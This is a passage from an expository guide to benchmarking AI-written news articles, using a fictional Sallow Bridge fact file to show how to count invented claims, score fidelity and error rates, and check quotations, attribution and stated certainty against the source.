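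Dates need more care in a news report than in a quiz. SynthWorlds shifts dates by 39 years, which gives one author a prize in 2043, and that would look odd in the news. Moving every date by 364 days keeps the weekdays the same and barely changes the season. If a model helps split the documents into numbered facts, it should do so after the renaming, so that it can't draw on memorized facts. MemoReason took two hours per document, so 30 fictional versions would take about 60 hours.

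Five models writing three articles from each version would produce 900 articles. Each article needs a fresh session, or the model might carry facts from one version to the other.

Before anyone checks for inventions, a program can replace the real names in every article with the twin's, so that a judge model can't rely on its memory of the real bridge when deciding whether the file supports a claim. However, a name that the writer added from memory won't be in the replacement table and may reveal the real bridge. Judge models can at least recognise that a true statement is unsupported. The judge in *LEMON* flagged a correct explanation of DNA replication that was missing from the source, although the Sallow Bridge rules would allow that kind of general knowledge.

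People then check every unsupported claim in the articles with real names against outside sources, and label it "true but not in the file" or "false". Research on summaries has used similar labels for years. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) divides the names and other details that a summary adds into factual and non-factual ones. *FaithBench* (2024) calls an addition "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept it. In an article written from a reporter's notes, claims with either label still count as inventions, but their causes differ. A correct and obscure date almost certainly comes from the model's memory, while a wrong one could be a guess or a garbled memory.

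Suppose Sallow Bridge were the fictional twin of a real bridge that opened in 1928, and the file didn't mention the opening. If an article about the real bridge gives an opening year, the addition is true only if the year is 1928. Any opening year in the article about Sallow Bridge is false because the bridge doesn't exist, but if the article gives 1928, the model has probably recognised the real bridge. Tighidet and colleagues ran a comparable check on their reasoning questions. When a model got a fictional version wrong, its answer matched the answer to the real version only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time.

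A few additions, such as "residents were shaken", will fit neither label because nobody can check them. Those need a separate count.

The same files could also show how much news value depends on history. One group of editors would weight the facts in the real file, and another would weight those in its disguised twin. If the two groups agree about as closely as two groups rating the same file, the disguise has had little effect on the weights. If the editors of the real file give much more weight to the old inspection because they remember what that county did last time, the twin isn't testing the same judgment.

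### Rankings and gaps

The scores on the fictional and real versions don't have to match. If every model averaged an extra half an invention per article on real files, a newsroom could still use the fictional ones to pick the best model and see how far ahead it was. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) argues that, for machine-written questions, a stable order matters more than equal accuracy because people mostly use evaluations to compare models. It also shows that this order can be lost when the questions are too easy, as one such set gave the models very similar scores and ranked them strangely.

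The trouble starts when real names affect models unequally. Take two hypothetical models with these average numbers of inventions per article:

| Model | Fictional files | Real files | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Model A makes half an invention fewer per article than the other model on fictional files, but 1.2 more on real ones. A newsroom that chose Model A based on the fictional results and published 100 articles a week would give its editors 300 inventions to catch instead of 180. The reason may be that Model A learned more facts in training. It learned none about the fictional Sallow Bridge, so it sticks to the file, but for names in its training data it adds dates and job titles that the reporter never supplied.

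The two labels could change the choice again. If 2.4 of A's 3.0 inventions were true and 0.5 of B's 1.8 were, A would make 0.6 false statements per article and B 1.3. A newsroom that checks drafts only against the reporter's notes would still prefer B, since its editors can't tell which inventions are true. A newsroom with a research desk might reasonably prefer A.

The size of the gap between two models matters even when their order holds. Suppose A made 1.7 inventions on real files instead of 3.0. It would still beat B, but by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and a newsroom might sensibly choose B if it cost half as much.

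A reversal also has to be larger than chance would produce. If the difference between A and B on real files had a standard deviation of 2.5 across files, the 95% margin of error from 30 files would be about ±0.9, so a gap of 1.2 would only slightly exceed it.

Rankings from synthetic tests have failed to carry over before, though in a study that used synthetic questions about real documents. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) compared machine-written questions with human ones in systems that search a collection and then answer. The two sets of questions mostly produced the same ranking of search settings, but they often ranked language models differently, and on some measures the order was reversed. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions set a different kind of task, and that their style may have favoured certain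 models. The result matters for writing benchmarks because their purpose is to help people choose a model, but the study compared only five models, too few for a significance test.

### When a benchmark needs real files

Fictional files are enough to show that a model can follow the rules when its memory can't help. If a model changes Pellimore's words inside quotation marks or prints only the county's household count, an editor has good reason to distrust it with real notes too. Passing is weaker evidence that a model will handle real notes well, because what it remembers about real people and events may cause errors that can't occur with a fictional file.

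A benchmark needs files of real facts to estimate how many invented details a newsroom should expect per article. It also needs them to show whether a model adds knowledge from its training to its articles, and how often those additions are true. Anyone who wants to claim that one model is safer than another for stories about well-known people, or to recommend buying a model because it narrowly won on fictional files, needs to test the models on real files too. Judging a story against what a town already knows requires both real files and graders who know the town.

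*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia, 2026) recommends a similar mixture for systems that answer questions from documents. Generated questions averaged 15.7 words and drew on 165 sources, while real users' questions averaged 6.8 words and drew on 53. Systems that did well on the generated questions did substantially worse on the real ones. Kucia treats the generated questions as a test of what a system can do in ideal conditions and the real ones as a test of how well it handles vague requests.

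A news-writing benchmark should therefore report scores for fictional and real files separately. If it had 24 fictional files and six real ones, a single average would be 1.4 inventions per article for model A and 1.56 for model B, which would hide A's problem with real names.

Real files on famous subjects are the best way to find out whether a model adds remembered facts, but they probably overstate how often it would do so in a report on a parish council. A benchmark builder who can include only six real files could use three on famous subjects and three on recent local ones, and publish each group's scores separately.

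## Checking the article for invented and wrong claims

Comparisons between models, or between real and fictional files, are reliable only if two graders counting the inventions in an article would get nearly the same number. A grader splits the article into claims, rewords each one so that it makes sense on its own, and finds the relevant facts. The grader then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and grades the harm of any error.

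Suppose a model writes a 600-word article from the feature version of the Sallow Bridge file, which adds a reporter's notebook from 4 March. Like the file, the article is invented. It includes this passage:

> Freezing rain was falling on 2 March when inspectors found cracks in two of the bridge's main beams, worn out by decades of heavy lorries. The county closed the bridge the same day. Anneke Dorsall says she has knocked on every door, driven by a fear that the county would forget her neighbours.

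These three sentences contain at least seven claims:

| Claim | What the file contains | Label | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found cracks in two of Sallow Bridge's main beams. | Fact 2 | Supported | |
| Inspectors found the cracks on 2 March 2026. | Fact 2 | Supported | |
| Freezing rain was falling when inspectors found the cracks. | No weather for 2 March | Unsupported | Minor |
| Heavy lorries wore out the two beams. | No cause | Unsupported | Serious |
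| The county closed Sallow Bridge on 2 March 2026. | Fact 1 gives 3 March | Contradicted | Misleading |
| Anneke Dorsall says she has knocked on every door. | Quotation 4 | Supported | |
| Dorsall did so because she feared the county would forget her neighbours. | No motive | Unsupported | Misleading |

An error is minor if readers would understand the events the same way without it, and misleading if it changes what they believe happened. It is serious if it could harm someone or misplace blame. The wrong closing date is misleading because it makes the county look a day quicker than it was. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union make a similar distinction in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), where a "significant issue" is one that could materially mislead the user.

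Counting contradicted and unsupported claims separately is useful because they show different faults. A writer who gives the wrong date has misread the supplied facts, while one who mentions rain when the facts don't has added a detail.

### Splitting the article

Much of this procedure comes from FActScore, a 2023 method by Min and colleagues. It breaks a long text into "atomic" claims, each with one piece of information, and checks them against a source of knowledge. In *Truth or Mirage?* (2026), Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues use the same approach in LLM-Oasis, a large Wikipedia-based test of fact-checking systems. They told GPT-4 to write claims of at most 15 words that needed no further context and had a noun, not a pronoun, as the subject. Five linguists checked a sample and found 96.8% of the claims correct.

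Some of the mistakes came from conditional sentences. One passage discussed what would happen if interest rates were the main motive for international investment, and GPT-4 extracted the claim that interest rates motivate international investment. Careless extraction could likewise turn "If the county had made the repairs in 2024, the bridge might still be open" into the claim that the county made the repairs. The grader would then mark the writer down for something the article never said.

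The linguists did not check whether GPT-4 had missed any claims, because that would have meant reading every passage in full. Missed claims matter a great deal in a benchmark, because an invention that is left off the list can't lower the score. Adjectives often contain the claims that get missed. For example, the phrase "the crumbling bridge" includes the claim that the bridge is crumbling, although the file reports only cracks. One safeguard is to highlight the words that each claim covers and have a person read the rest.

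Claims, like the facts in the file, can be too large or too small. If the whole first sentence of the Sallow Bridge passage is treated as one claim, the detail about the lorries makes all of it unsupported, and the article gets no credit for reporting the cracks correctly. Splitting too finely produces claims such as "Sallow Bridge has beams", which a writer is unlikely to get wrong. A sensible unit is the smallest statement that an editor might want to correct separately.

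### Deciding what counts as support

In this test, a claim with no support counts as an invention, but checking tools built for other purposes may accept it. The checker that Scirè and colleagues built looks up 30 passages for each claim and accepts the claim if none of them confirms or contradicts it. On the Sallow Bridge article, it would probably catch the wrong date but accept the rain, the lorries and Dorsall's fear.

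A grader would also be too strict to reject the claim that the closure came about two years after inspectors recommended repairs. The file doesn't state this, but it follows from the dates. But "The closure halved the bakery's sales" doesn't necessarily follow, because the file has only the baker's figure for one day, and bad weather might have kept customers away. The article could safely say that, according to the baker, sales on the day after the closure were half their normal level. Graders can make these decisions more consistent by writing down the numbers of the facts they used and what they inferred from them.

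The general knowledge that the assignment allows should stay out of the count altogether. Otherwise a writer could improve the score by adding truisms.

Human journalists add outside information too. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) cites a review of summaries that BBC journalists wrote for their own articles. In 37% of the English summaries, reviewers found information that a reader couldn't infer from the article. Some of it was background knowledge, and some was as harmless as a full name where the article gave only the surname. A journalist who writes a comparison article without getting the same rules as the models may therefore lose points for normal newsroom practice.

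### When true claims add up to a false account

An article can mislead readers even if the file supports every claim in it. Suppose an article reads, "The county received several complaints about the bridge in 2025. Inspectors recommended repairs to two beams." Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that the complaints came first. The inspectors made their recommendation in March 2024, so readers won't realize how long the county had known about the problem.

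The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* is useful here because it has separate categories for errors of chronology, cause, scope, relations and logic. Its examples come from chatbots' answers to questions about the news, but a news article can contain the same errors. One ChatGPT answer gave a total of only seven bird flu cases "in the UK and Europe", when seven was the number for the UK alone. A Perplexity answer described Vladimir Putin as having been president for 25 years, although he spent four of them as prime minister. The error may have come from misreading a source that said he had ruled for 25 years.

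Perplexity also treated a Georgian news site's silence about an alleged event as evidence that the event had not happened. A writer could easily make the same mistake with the Sallow Bridge file, which records no reply to the baker's three phone calls, by stating as fact that the county never replied. A writer could also overstate the scope of a claim, for example by writing "sales have halved since the closure" when the baker's figure covers a single day.

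The remedy is to reread the whole article after splitting it into claims, and list any order, cause or scope it implies as a separate claim. "The complaints came before the recommendation" is then a claim that the file contradicts, and the grader can count it like any other error.

### What human checkers agree on

*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents a procedure for people to find errors in machine-written sports reports. Three early neural systems had written 21 basketball reports from tables of game statistics. Three paid checkers marked every error in each report and assigned it to one of six categories, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

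| Category | Errors found | Errors all three checkers put in this category | A Sallow Bridge equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 | A detour of 40 kilometres |
| Name | 105 | 75 | Calling the engineer Wrenfield |
| Word | 80 | 29 | "Collapsed" for "closed" |
| Context (literally true but misleading) | 19 | 7 | Complaints that seem to come before the 2024 report |
| Not checkable | 6 | 1 | What the engineer was worried about |
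| Other | 3 | 1 | A sentence that makes no sense |

The checkers marked another 21 errors but reached no majority on their category, which brings the total to 418, or about 20 in a report of 289 words. The systems are long obsolete, but the procedure is still a good model. Agreement on the category of error was high, with a kappa of 0.79. Thomson and Reiter calculated this after correcting labels that broke their instructions, so the raw agreement was lower.

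Even careful checkers miss errors. For 103 of the 397 errors that had a majority category, one of the three checkers had marked nothing, usually through oversight, so each checker left an average of about 9% of these errors unmarked. The checkers had passed a qualifying test that required finding at least 70% of the known errors in a sample text. Of the 18 people who attempted the test, ten made no effort and four tried but failed. The whole process cost about $30 per report.

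When a sentence could be corrected in several ways, a benchmark can borrow their rule and count the fewest changes that would make it true. Suppose an article says that in 2024 the bridge scored 31 and had cracks in two main beams. If changing the year would make both statements true, the sentence has one error.

Thomson and Reiter's definition of an error needs changing, though. They counted only statements that were untrue in the real world, so a system with no information about a team's next game made no error if it guessed the opponent correctly. A test based on a fact file should count that guess as invented, because the file doesn't support it. This change also makes the "not checkable" category unnecessary, because a claim about someone's private worries is unsupported unless the file contains them.

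### How well automatic checkers do

Checking every article this way takes too long for a large benchmark, and researchers have been trying to automate it for years. *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) reports the results of a contest on the same kind of basketball report. The best automatic checker found 69% of the errors, and 76% of the errors it reported were real. No automatic checker found any context errors. The best one read each sentence separately, so it could not notice that a player described alongside one team belonged to the other. Today's models can read the whole article at once, but a pipeline that splits the text and checks each claim alone has the same limitation.

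LLM-Oasis shows that how well a model detects false claims depends heavily on the form of the task. GPT-4 changed one claim in each of many short Wikipedia passages, and models then had to tell the altered passages from accurate ones. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 60.8% from memory and 68.0% with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, where guessing would score 50%. When Scirè and colleagues gave GPT-4o one claim at a time with the exact evidence, it scored up to 93.9%. Checking an article against a short fact file is much closer to this easier task. But the altered claims contradicted the evidence, and an added detail that the evidence doesn't mention may be harder to catch.

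Claims are harder to check against longer documents. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark of 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and an instruction to use only that document. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The team tried several prompts for its judge models. When asked for one verdict on a whole response, GPT-4o passed 94% of the responses that people had marked as inaccurate. A stricter prompt, which made it label every sentence, cut this to 32% but raised the share of accurate responses it failed from 1% to 17%.

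Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, reran the benchmark with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. They also tested how well models answered short factual questions from memory. These are some of the results from December 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the table:

| Model | Responses that passed, using a supplied document | Questions answered correctly from memory |
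|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fewer of its responses passed when it had to keep to a supplied document. A model's score for general knowledge is therefore a poor guide for a newsroom that wants articles written from a reporter's notes.

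The judges' mistakes make the pass rates doubtful. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, 252 rated accurate and 68 inaccurate. Their figures imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 inaccurate responses but also failed 69 of the accurate ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly failed 42. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the human ratings more often than either model, but it would have found no errors. So a pass rate of 70% does not mean that 30% of the responses contained an invention. The benchmark also leaves out creative writing and requests that need complex reasoning, so it is an easier test than writing a feature.

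Locating the invented words is harder still. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports results on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people marked the exact words that the source material didn't support. The score is an F1 based on how many characters the machine's marks share with the human marks. A small model that Dong and colleagues trained on RAGTruth's own labels scored 63.3 out of 100, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 51.8 and GPT-5 at 42.9. GPT-5 flagged 71% of the text that people had marked, but only 31% of what it flagged matched their marks.

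Some of these disagreements are trivial. If a person marks "freezing rain" and the machine marks the whole clause, the machine loses points even though both found the same invention. Dong and colleagues' model scored 84.8 on the simpler task of detecting whether a text contained any hallucination.

Even a good checker can overcount errors, because most claims in a decent article are true. Suppose a checker is right 94% of the time about both supported claims and errors, roughly the best result on single claims in LLM-Oasis. The Sallow Bridge article has 40 claims, of which 36 are supported. The checker would probably catch all four errors but also flag about two supported claims, reporting six errors in total. It would also report about two errors in an article that had none. Testing more articles would not help, because the false alarms would continue at the same rate.

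A practical approach is to have a model check the claims first and a person make the final decisions. In the 2021 contest, a team from Laval University used software to highlight possible errors, which one person then reviewed and added to. Together they found 84% of the errors, and 88% of the errors they reported were real. The software alone found 50%, and only a third of the errors it reported were real. For the bridge article, a person should review every claim that the model marks as contradicted or unsupported, along with a random sample of those it marks as supported, to estimate how many errors the model misses.

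### Invented scenes in narrative writing

Features pose another problem, because an invented scene can consist largely of true details. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined 366 short first-person pieces about Renze's life that ChatGPT models had drafted the year before. The models had a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not Renze's records. A language model then compared the main scene in each piece with Renze's memoirs, published writing and other documents.

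A scene counted as verified only if the record confirmed that specific scene, so an invented event set at one of Renze's real workplaces failed. Of the 366 pieces, 354 (96.7%) failed. The record contradicted only 19 of them. The rest failed for lack of evidence, and some of their scenes may have happened without being recorded.

Renze repeated the experiment with newer models on 60 of the days. Every piece that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote without the records failed. When GPT-5.4 received excerpts from the records and was told to use only corroborated material, 83.3% of its pieces still failed.

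The 96.7% figure has little bearing on articles written from a fact file, because those models had to produce a personal anecdote with almost no information about the person and could hardly avoid inventing one. The 83.3% figure is more relevant, but it probably overstates the risk. The assignment still called for an anecdote to match each day's quotation, whether or not the excerpts contained a suitable one. The raters, who were also language models, saw only excerpts found by a search, so they may have missed evidence elsewhere in the record. That record also covers only one person's life. The result suggests that models may invent scenes when an assignment requires ones that the material doesn't contain, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would do so when a reporter's notes supply the scenes.

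The audit's method carries over to features. Suppose the Sallow Bridge article says that at 6.40 am on 4 March, Tobias Wrenfield put a full tray of rolls back on the rack, then walked to the barrier and stared at the empty road. The notebook supports the time, the date, the man and the rolls, so most of the claims pass. But the model made up the baker's moment at the barrier, which is the part readers will remember. A grader should therefore also judge each scene as a whole, and pass it only if the notebook records its events.

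Simple labels work best for checking claims. Two other language models rechecked samples of the original pieces and agreed with the first rater on whether a scene was verified in 95% and 98% of cases. They agreed much less often on the type of failure. In one piece, Renze worked 80-hour weeks at the software company Evernote. Renze did work there, but the hours aren't in the record. The first rater labeled the claim as having no basis in the record, while the other two labeled it as an invention in a real setting.

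### Turning the labels into scores

The Sallow Bridge article has 600 words and 40 claims. The file supports 36 of them, contradicts one (the closing date) and does not support three (the rain, the lorries and Dorsall's motive). Two formulas summarise the result:

Fidelity = supported claims / all claims checked = 36 / 40 = 90%

Errors per 1,000 words = 1,000 × (contradicted + unsupported claims) / words = 1,000 × 4 / 600 ≈ 6.7

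Fidelity depends on how finely the grader splits the text. If another grader split the 36 supported claims into 72 but still counted four errors, fidelity would rise to 94.7%. The error rate would stay at 6.7 because the number of errors and the word count would be the same.

But padding can lower the error rate. If the model stretched the same material to 1,200 words with remarks such as "only time will tell", the rate would halve to 3.3, while fidelity would stay at 90% because those remarks contain no claims to check. Reporting both figures makes either kind of distortion easier to spot.

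Readers and editors may care more about the plain count. Thomson and Reiter suggested that publishable sports reports should average fewer than one error each, and preferably no more than one error in every ten reports. By that standard, an article with four errors is far from ready, even though 90% sounds respectable. The harm grades should appear next to the count, since an editor would worry much more about the lorries than about the rain.

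A writer can score perfectly on both fidelity and error rate by saying very little. For example, an entire article might read: "Inspectors have found cracks in Sallow Bridge, and the county has closed it. Drivers face a detour. The county has set no date for reopening." The file supports every claim, so fidelity is 100% and the error rate is zero.

Jacovi and colleagues found the same problem with answers such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", given to someone who had asked for the reasons. Their benchmark fails an answer if all three judge models agree that it doesn't address the request. This lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. But the filter catches only the emptiest responses, and the short Sallow Bridge article might well pass because it does report the closure. The article never mentions that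 inspectors recommended repairs two years earlier. Neither figure reflects this omission, because both count only what the article contains.

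## Checking quotations, attribution and stated certainty

A grader who compares only an article's content with the fact file can miss changes in who said something, what words they used, or how certain the claim is. For example, an article that states the baker's sales figure as established fact still matches the content of fact 13. Graders therefore need to check wording and attribution separately.

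### Opinions that turn into facts

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested AI tools on the kind of document research journalists do for investigations. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that gives citations with its answers. The questions ranged from broad (the main arguments for a ban) to specific (testimony and data from one court case, with page numbers). Each tool answered all five questions using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100, for a total of 40 responses.

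One of the researchers checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them (30%). Several hallucinations contained fabricated quotations. In another, ChatGPT described a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited.

Most of the errors were less obvious. The tools described documents in ways the text didn't support, such as "written for a general audience". They also failed to say whose opinion they were reporting, so a senator's view from a hearing became a statement of fact about TikTok's dangers. Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift. Cautious wording didn't always prevent it, because "is seen as" still leaves out who holds the view.

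The 30% figure is rough. Even if the 40 responses were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, and they weren't, because they all came from the same five questions. There was only one annotator, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed. The documents covered one topic, and the tools, which date from July and August 2025, were answering questions, not writing articles. Current tools may do much better. The kinds of error are more useful to a benchmark builder than the rate, because they show what a grader should look for.

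### Matching the words inside quotation marks

On 14 April 2026, the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The quotation also ran in print, on page A7, and stayed online until 1 May, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), the editors explained that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. A reader seems to have spotted the problem first, replying to the reporter on Bluesky the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*.

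The Cleveland desk also found most of its hallucinations in quotations, but these are the easiest part of an article to check against a fact file because the file records the exact words. A program can search the file for the exact text of every passage in quotation marks.

The program should search only the file's quotations, not its facts. Fact 14 summarises what the county engineer, Ruth Pellimore, said about complaints. An article could put that summary in quotation marks and attribute it to Pellimore. The words would match the file, but they are the file builder's, so the article would make the same error as the Times.

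The rules for matching quotations to a source can change the score a great deal. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a test in which models picked out parents' concerns from interviews and gave a quotation for each. The instructions didn't say that quotations had to be exact. Ignoring differences in spacing and character format, only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the transcript. Ignoring punctuation as well raised the figure to 59.4%. The percentages are imprecise because the test used only ten interviews, but a benchmark has to publish its matching rules.

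*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of match: exact matches, matches that differ only in formatting such as capital letters or minor symbols, and matches with an ellipsis in the middle. The bridge assignment can use similar rules. The program ignores the difference between straight and curly quotation marks, and allows a comma in place of a final full stop before "she said". Writers may quote part of a sentence, but they must mark any cut in the middle with an ellipsis. The pieces must come from the same quotation and stay in their original order. Writers may not add words, even in square brackets.

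A shortened quotation can follow every rule and still distort what the speaker meant. Pellimore's first quotation is "We closed the bridge as soon as we knew it was unsafe." An article could print it as "We closed the bridge as soon as … it was unsafe." Both pieces match the original, but without "we knew" she claims the county acted the moment the bridge became dangerous. A person therefore has to read each shortened quotation next to the full one.

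The sentence that introduces a quotation also needs checking. Zhang and colleagues had 14 models answer 222 questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with a verbatim quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied a matching quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims and partly supported most of the rest. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so the model had often quoted too narrow a passage for a claim that the guidelines did support.

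In a news article, the gap is more likely to contain an invented claim. Suppose an article reads, "Pellimore blamed a shortage of money. 'I can't give anyone a date, and I won't guess,' she said." The quotation is accurate, but in the file she never mentions money.

### Checking who said it

After matching the words, the grader checks that the article names the right speaker. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes a mistake at the Sacramento Bee. The paper's owner, McClatchy, has an AI tool that rewrites finished stories for different audiences. In the tool's version of a story about sexual assault allegations against a former congressman, one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The original story's reporters reviewed that version and missed the mistake. McClatchy says only that an editor thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

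A quotation's placement can also mislead readers. If Pellimore's "as soon as we knew" comes straight after a sentence about the 2024 inspection report, readers may think she is talking about that report. To prevent arguments over what a quotation refers to, the file can include the question each speaker was answering.

Santa Clara University's benchmark gives some idea of how much of this work a model can do. For the 2026 version, trained students went through 43 published news articles and marked 645 statements that the reporter could not have included without a source. They also recorded who or what each source was and the "source justification", the text that explains why that source is in the story. Vincent then gave 13 models the same articles and definitions.

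| Task | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the statements that come from a source | 62% | 84% |
| Identifying the type of source, such as a person or a document | 88% | 93% |
| Giving the source's name | 80% | 90% |
| Giving the source's title | 80% | 89% |
| Finding the source justification | 28% | 56% |

Only three models scored at least 80% at finding the statements, the level Vincent treats as a rough minimum for practical use. They had little trouble with quotation marks or phrases such as "according to", but more with indirect speech. For example, three models missed a sentence that began "Several of them said they were confused". Such sentences are common in news, and fewer than half of the 645 statements contained a direct quotation.

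The students' marks are a fairly solid standard of comparison. When two students independently marked the same six articles, their agreement was at least 0.88 on every task, where 1 is perfect. The models' results are weaker evidence for anyone choosing a grader today, because the models all date from 2025 or earlier and ran with reasoning turned off. In *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found the same two weaknesses when they tested six models on 34 articles.

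These results suggest having a model check names and titles, and a person check whether the article explains why a source is worth hearing. For example, Tobias Wrenfield's complaint about the bridge means more to readers who know his shop is at the foot of it.

The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can detect a missing attribution, because the models were given only the finished articles and searched for attributions that were there. Attribution drift removes the words that such a search would find. The grader should therefore start from the file. In the 20-fact version, facts 10, 13 and 14 rest on one person's word, and facts 6a and 6b are the disputed household counts. The grader finds each of these facts that the article uses and checks that the passage names its source. "Critics say" isn't enough when the only critic is Wrenfield. One attribution can cover several sentences if readers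 can tell that the same person is still speaking.

Documented facts usually don't need attribution. An article that added "according to the county notice" to every sentence about the closure would be accurate but tiresome, and it would make the baker's estimate look as certain as an official record.

### Checking how sure anyone is

An article can also name the right source but make a claim sound more certain than it was in that source. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers as if for the New York Times. The level of certainty changed in 44.3% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4 nano and 75.3% of those by a version of Gemini 3.1. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The models that changed the level of certainty most often tended to use the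 language of science journalism, with stronger verbs such as "discovered".

Those percentages count slight changes as well as clear ones, so they don't mean that three-quarters of Gemini's sentences would mislead readers. Human writers make such changes too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings become inflated as they pass through the media, though that figure and Gemini's come from different measures.

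Repeated rewriting can raise the stated certainty further. When a version of Claude 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. With the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first rewrite. A newsroom that sends a draft back to a model several times should compare the final version with the notes rather than the previous draft.

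Some changes of this kind are easy to miss because the new wording sounds like a tidier version of the old. Suppose the Sallow Bridge file also contained these three statements:

| Wording in the file | Wording in the article | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge may reopen to pedestrians in June. | The bridge will reopen to pedestrians in June. | A possibility became a promise. |
| Divers found no evidence of damage to the piers. | The piers are undamaged. | Divers can miss damage, especially in murky water. |
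| The county has not verified the association's count. | The association's count is wrong. | An unchecked number became a false one. |

*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist of questions for summaries. Two of them are whether a summary omits hedging words such as "may" or "suggests", and whether it presents a speculative idea as an established fact. A grader could use both for articles with hardly any change.

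Belem and colleagues' procedure is also worth copying. They showed a judge model the original and the rewrite side by side, without identifying which was which, and asked which was more certain. They then repeated the comparison with the order reversed and counted the pair as a tie if the two answers conflicted. This guards against bias towards whichever text comes first.

People often disagree, however, about how much certainty a statement expresses. Agreement among the study's 129 human annotators was only about 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The judge model's ratings tracked the human consensus somewhat better than the average annotator's did, but a consensus among people who disagree this much is an unreliable standard. A benchmark should therefore lower an article's fidelity score only for clear changes, such as "may" becoming "will", and report smaller changes separately.

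Telling models to preserve uncertainty seems to help, but only partly. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested this on medical text, where a summary can turn a possible diagnosis into a definite one. With a more guarded prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for preserving uncertainty in summaries rose from 43% to 63%. Most of the distortion made claims sound more certain. The bridge assignment requires writers to leave open questions open, so an article that presents one as settled breaks a stated rule.

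### Two more errors in the bridge article

In the earlier check, the grader labelled 36 of the 40 claims in the 600-word article on Sallow Bridge as supported, but two of those 36 now fail.

One is a quotation in which the article has Pellimore say, "We closed the bridge the moment we knew it was unsafe." In the file, she says "as soon as" instead of "the moment". The claim passed before because the meaning is the same, but the assignment told writers to copy quotations word for word.

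The other is the sentence "The county ignored the 2024 warning," which the article states as fact. In the feature version of the file, the reporter's notebook attributes those words to Maud Tillerby, an opposition member of the county council, as her opinion. The records show only that the county hadn't made the repairs. It might have been waiting for money or a contractor, and neither would amount to ignoring the warning.

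The grader relabels the quotation as contradicted, because the file gives different words, and the accusation as unsupported. Both figures get worse:

Fidelity = 34 / 40 = 85%, down from 90%

Errors per 1,000 words = 1,000 × 6 / 600 = 10, up from 6.7

The altered quotation is a minor error, but the accusation is a serious one because no document in the file establishes that the county made a deliberate choice. Adding "according to Maud Tillerby, an opposition councillor" would have fixed the second error.

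## Measuring which of the given facts the article uses

A writer can fix an unsupported sentence by correcting or deleting it, and either change raises fidelity. Enough deleting would reduce the Sallow Bridge article to the three-sentence version that scored 100% without mentioning the 2024 inspection report. Omissions are common in practice. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) note in *OmitEHR* that evaluations of language models' medical record summaries now find missing information to be the most common failure.

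The simplest measure is recall, the number of facts the article uses divided by the number in the file. But a writer can get a perfect score by copying out all 20 facts, and the green paint on the railings counts as much as the 2024 inspection report.

### The coverage score

Coverage corrects for this by weighting the facts:

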